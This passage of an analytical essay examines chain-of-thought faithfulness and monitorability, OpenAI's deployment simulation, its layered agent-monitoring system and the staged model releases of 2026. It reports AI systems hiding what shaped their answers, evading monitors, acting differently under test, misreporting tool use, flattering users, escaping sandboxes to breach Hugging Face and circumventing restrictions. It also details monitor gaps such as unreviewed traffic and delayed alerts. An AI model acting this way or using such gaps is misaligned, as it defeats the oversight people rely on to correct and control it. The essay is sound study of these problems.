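This score needs a correction for chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. In an invented example, 200 answers change after a hint is added and 50 of the chains of thought mention the hint, so the score is 25%. If 20 of those answers would have changed anyway, the hint mattered in only 180 cases and the score rises to about 28%. The two models' scores would still be low after a correction of this size.

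Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that tested Claude models this way, by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. The bank could change the debt ratio from "45%" to "25%" partway through the reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still advised refusal, the debt ratio probably mattered less than the text implied, though the model might also have noticed the mistake and gone back to the application.

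*Lie to Me* also reviews a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models not trained to reason at length. That comparison used one kind of hint and one set of questions. Faithfulness seems to depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single percentage isn't enough to determine how far to trust one loan recommendation.

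Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava dispute how these experiments count failures. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they asked three fairly small Llama and Gemma models multiple-choice questions, then asked again after adding that a Stanford professor favoured a different answer, which they had picked at random. Like Anthropic, they studied the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. They argue that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

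A branch manager might add a note to the loan file predicting that the applicant will default. The note might lead the model to look harder for weaknesses, find her short employment history and refuse her because of that history. The chain of thought would then include a real cause of the refusal but omit the note. Zaman and Srivastava are right that this differs from inventing a reason. But the stricter test is better for the applicant, because the note is what she would most want to challenge and the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

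### When the model has to write its reasoning

A model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The model may therefore have to do part of the computation for a hard problem in the text, but it may have computed the answer to an easy one before writing anything.

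In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that models have difficulty evading monitors when they need written reasoning to complete a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally do better when the reasoning is longer.

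But even necessary reasoning can be incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) consider the division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning too coarse and propose four levels of necessity. They tested monitoring at the lowest three levels by changing the conditions of hard, realistic prediction tasks, and found failures at all three.

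For example, the loan model may need to write out the applicant's income, debts and repayments because the sums are too long to do otherwise. But her religion could decide the outcome without being mentioned, since taking it into account requires no calculation. The written reasoning would then be necessary for the answer, and every figure in it could be correct, but it would omit the deciding factor. Long, careful reasoning is therefore better evidence of how the model did the arithmetic than of whether prejudice affected the decision.

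### Explaining an output and warning of misbehaviour

A chain of thought that explains a model's answer poorly can still include a fact that helps a monitor detect misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the two properties in its title. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the output. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Even a largely accurate account could omit the one fact a monitor needs.

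Warnings also accumulate over many cases, while explanations don't. If the reasoning cites religion in 12.4% of the decisions that religion changed, as Claude Sonnet 4's did, one refused applicant has a 12.4% chance of learning about it. If an auditor reads the reasoning behind 20 such decisions, and each is independent, the chance that at least one cites religion is

1 − (1 − 0.124)²⁰ ≈ 93%

One instance might be enough for the auditor to open an investigation, but the other applicants would still have no explanation. The auditor's task is also harder than the calculation suggests, because the auditor doesn't know in advance which decisions religion changed and would have to find them among thousands of others.

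A model's written reasoning is most useful as a warning when an action might or might not be innocent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which some systems were off limits. Astra often asked for permission to take certain actions, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its actions alone might suggest that it had mistaken an automated message for approval, but in some cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised the message as automated.

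Models can also mislead monitors that read their reasoning. Exame reports that in another simulation by the same institute, a newer OpenAI model missed 19% of the records in which Astra had broken the rules when it saw only Astra's actions, and 51% when it also saw Astra's full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or given the number of records, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are some evidence that more text does not always help a monitor. Exame also describes experiments in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions did not.

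### How developers measure monitorability

Researchers from several organisations made monitorability a shared goal in July 2025. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called models that reason in human language a "unique opportunity" for safety because people can check that reasoning for an intent to misbehave. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and recommended using such monitoring alongside other methods. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how training and design decisions would affect it.

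OpenAI has since built a set of tests in which one model performs a task and another, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. Researchers compare the monitor's answer with what they know to be true. The tests take three forms:

- They change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- They set a problem that has only a few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took.
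- They choose a property of the result that they can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and ask the monitor to detect it.

OpenAI scores a monitor by a quantity that, in its usual form, is

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything or clears everything scores zero. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because, if one session in 100 involves misbehaviour, a monitor that clears every session is right 99% of the time but catches no misbehaviour.

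OpenAI runs each test with a monitor that sees only the reasoning, one that sees only the actions and outputs, and one that sees both, to measure how much the reasoning adds. It has published much of the test material and added results to the system cards of older models, going back to o3, though some tests use private data. Outsiders can therefore repeat part of the work if the developer lets them see the reasoning. Apollo Research had access to Astra's chain of thought for two days but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

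### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". A monitor given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, as did a monitor given everything. A monitor given only the actions did better on Astra, though OpenAI attributes part of this gain to mistakes its monitor made about Sol.

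Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared equally long chains of thought, as one would expect if reasoning is easier to monitor when the model needs it to reach its answer. The gap did not close on two tests. In one of them, health questions included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason.

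That is the failure that should most worry a refused loan applicant, and it occurred in a model much newer than those in the hint experiments. But Astra's final answers to the same health questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In that test, the text written for users improved as an explanation while the chain of thought got worse, so it isn't safe to assume that the chain of thought always reveals more than the answer.

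Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK institute suggesting that the tasks it can manage this way, measured by how long a person would need, may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI does not plan to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. But if a model no longer needs written reasoning to do a task, a monitor has little evidence beyond the model's actions.

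Finally, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI measures this by telling models how to write their reasoning, such as only in lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had called the low scores of that time reassuring. OpenAI also said then that the test was meant as an early warning and that it did not know whether scores would stay low, and Astra's higher score came within six months.

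A model that can control its reasoning will not necessarily use that ability to conceal anything. OpenAI's most worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection. It released Astra because other tests showed that the model was better aligned than Sol. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks that employees had set, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

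This defence is partly circular, because OpenAI's monitoring system reads the reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so the monitor may miss more. But if the monitor caught 80% of serious cases for Sol, it would have to catch only about 37% for Astra for the two models to have behaved equally badly. A gap that large seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI finds a monitor can usually recognise without any reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle failures, such as deliberately poor work on a safety test, which look like honest mistakes.

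### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers can make a model harder to monitor by training it to write reasoning they approve of. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task. If the grader also marked down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model might learn not to cheat, or it might learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore tries not to reward or penalise the chain of thought. The Indian Express reports that under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning.

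While training some recent models, OpenAI accidentally let graders read the reasoning, and their scores fed into the reward. OpenAI investigated and concluded that these incidents were not very worrying in themselves, though it still expects that enough reward pressure on the reasoning would do damage. The safety organisation Redwood Research examined the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it. Outside review is useful here because a developer has an interest in finding that its mistake did no harm.

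Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways to lose monitorability. Rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants can reduce it, as can having the same model write both the reasoning and the answer that graders score. A model might also reason internally without writing its reasoning down.

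Fears about internal reasoning grew after reports that Astra uses a looped design, which runs the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. This lets the model take more successive steps without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is quite confident that the looped design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but this leaves open how much the design contributed to the model's ability to work without writing.

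Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki was one of the researchers behind the 2025 position paper. In November 2026, he and colleagues published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that better text prediction and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

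OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment extends to unfamiliar situations. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring needs, so that outsiders could see where monitoring first fails. Developers would choose the best available way to measure each indicator. This flexibility is sensible while methods are improving so quickly, but a decline could be hard to see if a company changed its method between two models.

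## Whether monitoring catches what testing misses

Before releasing a new model, a developer can estimate how often it will misbehave by running it on conversations that people had with an older model. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how the company tried it on its GPT-5 series. The results give some idea of how much a developer can learn before release and how much it has to leave to monitoring.

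### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Another model, the grader, counts how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
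5. After the release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They measured the error of each forecast as

error = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast)

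so an error of 2 means that the forecast was either double or half the real rate. The median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7.

A release decision may depend more on whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For banned content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. With so few cases, the simulation's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 64%. When Williams and colleagues included other kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

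The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no more accurate overall on the measure the researchers chose in advance. The simple forecast was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed. Rates did change by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the simulation came closer on 8 of these. It is therefore most useful when rates of misbehaviour have changed, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

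The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that only the simulated surroundings differed from real use. Most of the largest errors came from those surroundings, such as tools that responded differently. If the surroundings had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can probably fix much of this with better engineering, but until it does, a low forecast is not a safe reason to ignore a behaviour.

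The audit in step 3 did better with the same behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The audit would have revealed it before that model's release, but the researchers established this afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour. Even the GPT-5.4 forecasts involved some hindsight. The researchers finalised them before looking at the real rates, but used a version of the method that they had updated after the model's release.

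OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles ten million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would still happen almost 50 times a day. For a failure that occurs once in ten million messages, the chance that a simulation of a million messages contains even one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

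The sample also excludes business customers, software that connects through the API, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. A bank that sends loan files to the model through the API would fall outside it.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. OpenAI tried the method on a new model, GPT-5.5, using 120,000 sessions in which its staff had worked with GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. Letting the agent repeat its actions on live systems could have been dangerous, so another model imitated the tools' responses. Once this model had access to the original session, the code and past responses, a classifier could barely distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

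An auditor without access to private logs could still learn something about a model by using a version of the method with a public collection of conversations such as WildChat. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data.

### When a model recognises a test

Old conversations also look more real than invented tests, so a model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

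Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Whenever it takes the situation to be real, it misbehaves at a rate r. The tests will then show a rate of

(1 − a) · r

If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real sessions, the tests will show a misbehaviour rate of 1 in 1,000. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in a figure that is ten times too low.

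OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of those from traditional tests, which were mostly artificial examples. The closeness of the first two figures counts in the simulation's favour, because a model that can't tell the simulation from real use has no reason to behave differently in it. OpenAI found a similar match between real and simulated conversations when it searched the models' chains of thought for remarks about being tested. That check is weaker, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

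In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether any would sabotage safety research. They analysed separately whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so. A model that can make the distinction but rarely does may pass today's tests honestly, but its results could become unreliable if later training made it more likely to suspect it was being tested.

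Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. These models may have treated the tests as exercises with nothing at stake. A developer therefore can't correct its test results by assuming they are always too favourable.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Tests can also miss a failure because nobody checked for it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more flattering. The model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong.

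OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, and it released the update because of the test and trial results. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and other signs to change the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours.

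OpenAI reversed the release within four days, which is quick, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. Real use revealed the problem, though testers had noticed that something seemed off before the launch, so this was only partly a failure of detection. The small trial was misleading because people tend to like flattery, and a developer that judges a release by user approval will count this kind of failure as a success.

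Deployment Simulation could have compared the update with its predecessor on thousands of ordinary conversations, but to detect flattery it would have needed a grader that checked for it or an audit that classed it as a fault.

### The long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model it had designed to work alone on a problem for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff soon ran into failures that OpenAI's tests, designed for shorter tasks, had missed.

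In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to report results only on the company's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour getting around the restrictions that should have kept it from posting there. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

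OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the incident shows that a developer can undo little once information has left the company, even when only its own staff are using the model.

In another case, the model got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone, so a monitor that judged one action at a time could miss the bypass. OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and ask the user to review it. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

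Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it doesn't say how many, and that all the actions they missed were of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before taking effect. OpenAI may be right that the damage would have been small, but the command's failure is weak evidence for that.

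OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the first several weeks after it restored access. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing the model and describing the failures in detail. But he does not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to a model that keeps trying to escape its restrictions, because such models will also get better at escaping. The replay tested the safeguards only against the model that prompted them, so it does not show whether they would work on a more capable one.

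### Hugging Face and the missing monitors

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on this model got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI reports that the agents coordinated their work, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login credentials and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they also reached stored solutions to the test. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data.

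OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its agents, but it was not running on these tests. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as it stood in March. A model read the agents' reasoning and actions after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. This can show what an agent did, but it can't stop an agent that finishes before the review begins. In August OpenAI said it had focused monitoring on internal use and on the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

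The July incident therefore provides little evidence of how well the monitors of the time could detect an attack. It is better evidence that a developer can misjudge where it needs monitors. OpenAI had treated a test as less risky than real work, even though the test gave capable agents a reason to attack computer systems.

### From probes to people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the expanded system that the company published on 29 October. The system uses little computing power on most sessions and more on those that look suspicious.

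| Stage | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Pass a session on for review |
| Model reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools | Clear the session or pass it on |
| Investigating agents | The agent's full history, the purpose of its task and, for sensitive work, network records | Reconstruct events, run code in isolation and alert a person |
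| Human responders | The alert and the evidence behind it | Investigate and intervene |

In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A probe computes a score from a model's activations and flags the session if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers set the probe's weights by training it on labelled examples. If a deception probe flagged a bank's model while it assessed a loan, the bank would know that the activations resembled those in examples of deception. It would not know what, if anything, the model was concealing, whether that had affected the advice, or whether the resemblance was a coincidence.

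OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the sessions the probes did not flag. If the probes miss 20 bad sessions, this sample will include one of them on average, so it does little to catch individual failures. It is more useful for estimating how many the probes miss, which OpenAI can do by multiplying the failures found in the sample by 20. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI skips the probes for the training of its most advanced models and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and sends both straight to the reviewer.

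Four stages sound like four chances to catch a failure, as independent safeguards would be. But here a case must survive every stage to reach a person, because an early stage can dismiss it. Suppose the probes, the reviewer and the investigators each pass on 90% of the real failures they receive. Then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of failures reach a person, fewer than any one stage would have passed on. What OpenAI gains from the later stages is fewer false alarms.

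*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes similar systems from two other developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These also use probes first and a language model second, but they look for users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks rather than models that misbehave by themselves. In Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks, known ways around the safeguards succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method the company tried. At exactly 1%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer blocked the account first.

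### Two alerts

One of OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence that the new system works is a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point, so OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

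The second case was a real incident in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their isolation. According to The Tribune, the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

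The replay is the weaker evidence because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident and knew what the monitors had to find. A blind test would mix ordinary sessions with incidents that the monitors' builders had never seen. The September breach was at least new to the monitors, but OpenAI could report it only because the monitors caught it, and any breach they missed might still be unknown.

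Even if both incidents were a fair sample, two successes would prove little. A system that detects a share d of incidents catches n in a row with probability dⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest detection rate that the record leaves plausible:

d = 0.05^(1/n)

Detecting two incidents out of two shows, with 95% confidence, that the monitors catch at least about 22% of incidents. To show at the same confidence that they catch at least 90%, OpenAI would need 29 detections in a row. It also tests the monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but Diario TI notes that the company has not published detection rates and that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

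OpenAI reported that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of this advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol. A monitor's results may therefore not carry over when the company replaces its underlying model.

The speed of an alert matters only in relation to the speed of the harm. Monitoring can prevent a harm if

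time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is complete

In the replay, the left side had more than 30 hours to spare. In September, a person was reviewing the case after 18 minutes, which is fast enough to interrupt a long attack but not to stop an agent from copying a password or deleting a folder. A developer needs a safeguard that blocks such actions before they happen.

### What outside reviewers found

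METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its AI monitoring system. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored and another that could have let coding agents act with all the permissions of the person using them.

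The researchers also estimated that, for models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5, the system could check only about 75% to 94% of the agents' work, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If failures were spread evenly over the traffic, even a perfect monitor would have missed between 6% and 25% of them. Failures might be more common in the unchecked work, because an agent trying to avoid detection would have a reason to work there.

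These findings show what agents could have done, but not whether any agent used the weaknesses. They also describe the system on 21 July, before most of the expansion, so they can't be compared directly with the September alert. OpenAI now monitors all use of Codex by its staff, along with every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run of a model that equals or surpasses GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses in its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. METR's summary originally stated that every repair was complete, and METR corrected it on 29 October because one was still under way. The public has only that summary. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove whatever it considered sensitive from the published version. The reviewers were not free to disclose what it had removed.

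Even so, this is the best available evidence on the monitoring, because the people who collected it were trying to make the system fail. Within three weeks, two outsiders found gaps that OpenAI had left in a system it relied on. The public would learn far more from a similar review of the expanded system, with published detection rates, than from another replay.

### False alarms and working hours

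A monitor that catches most serious failures can still be hard to use when those failures are rare. Suppose 10 of a million sessions contain a serious failure, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. It will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. Reviewers will find nothing wrong in more than 99% of the alerts, and may start to dismiss them too quickly.

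If a second stage forwards all 9 real cases but only 1% of the false ones, about 19 alerts remain, and nearly half of them are real. This is why OpenAI needs the reviewer and the investigating agents. False alarms are still a problem. Diario TI reports that only the training of the most advanced models can trigger urgent alerts, which wake someone at any hour. Alerts from other work reach people during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off urgent alerts for internal Codex traffic.

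This weakens the replay considerably. The July incident began in an evaluation, not in training, so under these rules a similar escape at six on a Friday evening might wait until nine on Monday morning, a delay of 63 hours and about twice the warning that the replay gave. The attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause a model's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The delay would then matter much less, though every unanswered false alarm would interrupt somebody's work.

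OpenAI had the same difficulty with the long-running model. It made the first safeguards deliberately cautious, then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss real failures that score just below it.

True alarms also create a difficulty during training. When the monitor flags an attempt, OpenAI leaves the attempt's reward unchanged and keeps it in the training data, for the same reason that it tries to keep graders away from the chain of thought. This protects the monitor, but an attempt that succeeded by cheating may still earn a reward, so other parts of training have to discourage cheating.

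### Privacy and people outside the conversation

A monitor usually has to read what people write in order to find a failure. For example, a loan file contains the applicant's income, debts and family circumstances, and may reveal her religion or an illness. OpenAI removes names and other identifying details before it replays ChatGPT conversations, and it publishes only overall rates. But an unusual combination of job, town and illness can still identify someone. The loan applicant may also never have agreed to anything, because the bank sent her file.

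Companies can limit this monitoring by forbidding the developer to keep their data. OpenAI honours such agreements in its monitoring of outside customers, which covers models above its critical threshold for cybersecurity when they use tools. Under these agreements, the monitor has less context to recognise a failure that develops over several sessions. With or without them, the monitor misses requests that arrive through one of OpenAI's older interfaces. Unlike the internal system, it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive its alerts, so a customer such as a bank may have to decide what an alert means.

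In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes another way to find failures that nobody anticipated. A reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, including signs they don't know they are giving. Users' approval hid the harm from the flattering version of GPT-4o, and this method might have caught some of it. It also requires reading private conversations more closely than a search for banned content does.

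The method works only if the person harmed is in the conversation. When the bank's model gives bad advice about an applicant, the user is a loan officer, who may be satisfied with it. The applicant's reaction appears months later in a complaint to the bank, if at all, so monitoring the model's sessions will not catch it. To find such harm, the bank would have to compare refusal rates between groups, rerun old files with details changed, and follow what happened to the people it turned down.

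## What the staged releases of 2026 show

A staged release is worthwhile only if what a developer learns at one stage can change the next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted access to their most capable models at some point between April and September 2026. Most of these restrictions were about cybersecurity.

| Model | Who got access | For how long | Who decided | What they learned | What changed |
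|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April, about 150 more from June | About two months before Anthropic released a similar model to the public | Anthropic | Partners' software had more than 10,000 serious flaws | Anthropic widened access and shifted its support towards repairs |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone (Fable); selected partners (Mythos) | Fable: 3 days, then 19 days offline | Anthropic launched them; the US government forced the withdrawal | Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards | Anthropic added a safeguard and promised the government more access |
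| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 partners | 13 days | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Testers could get past the safeguards | OpenAI says it fixed this before the public release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rollout from 3 September; strongest cyber functions only for a small group of testers | Until OpenAI widens access to those functions | OpenAI | The model had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | OpenAI paused some work, strengthened safeguards and held functions back |
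| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public access | – | OpenAI | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved the October release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | A restricted group at first, from 30 September | – | Google | – | – |

A developer may restrict access to a model in order to learn how it behaves, to let defenders repair software before attackers have similar abilities, or to satisfy a government. The reason affects when the stage should end. A developer that wants to learn should wait until it has the evidence it was looking for, and wait longer if the evidence is bad. A head start for defenders can end once they have made enough repairs, or once rival models make the restriction pointless. A restriction that a government asked for ends when officials agree.

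Of the reasons to stage a release, only learning about the model addresses the problem that nobody can read its reasoning. This learning provides evidence of how the model behaves but doesn't explain why. Even a developer that understood its model perfectly would have reason to give defenders a head start and would have to obey the law.

### Mythos Preview and the defenders

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview mainly to help defenders. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* describes giving a "head start" to organisations responsible for critical software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

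That is a lot of information, mostly about the partners' software. Anthropic also learned that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them, so it planned to shift its support toward those steps.

The preview probably revealed less about the safeguards that ordinary users would later encounter. Security teams needed the model to do what those safeguards block, so their sessions could not show how well the safeguards work.

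### Fable 5 and the government's order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic described it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to selected partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for dangerous requests and route them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to study attacks that span many requests.

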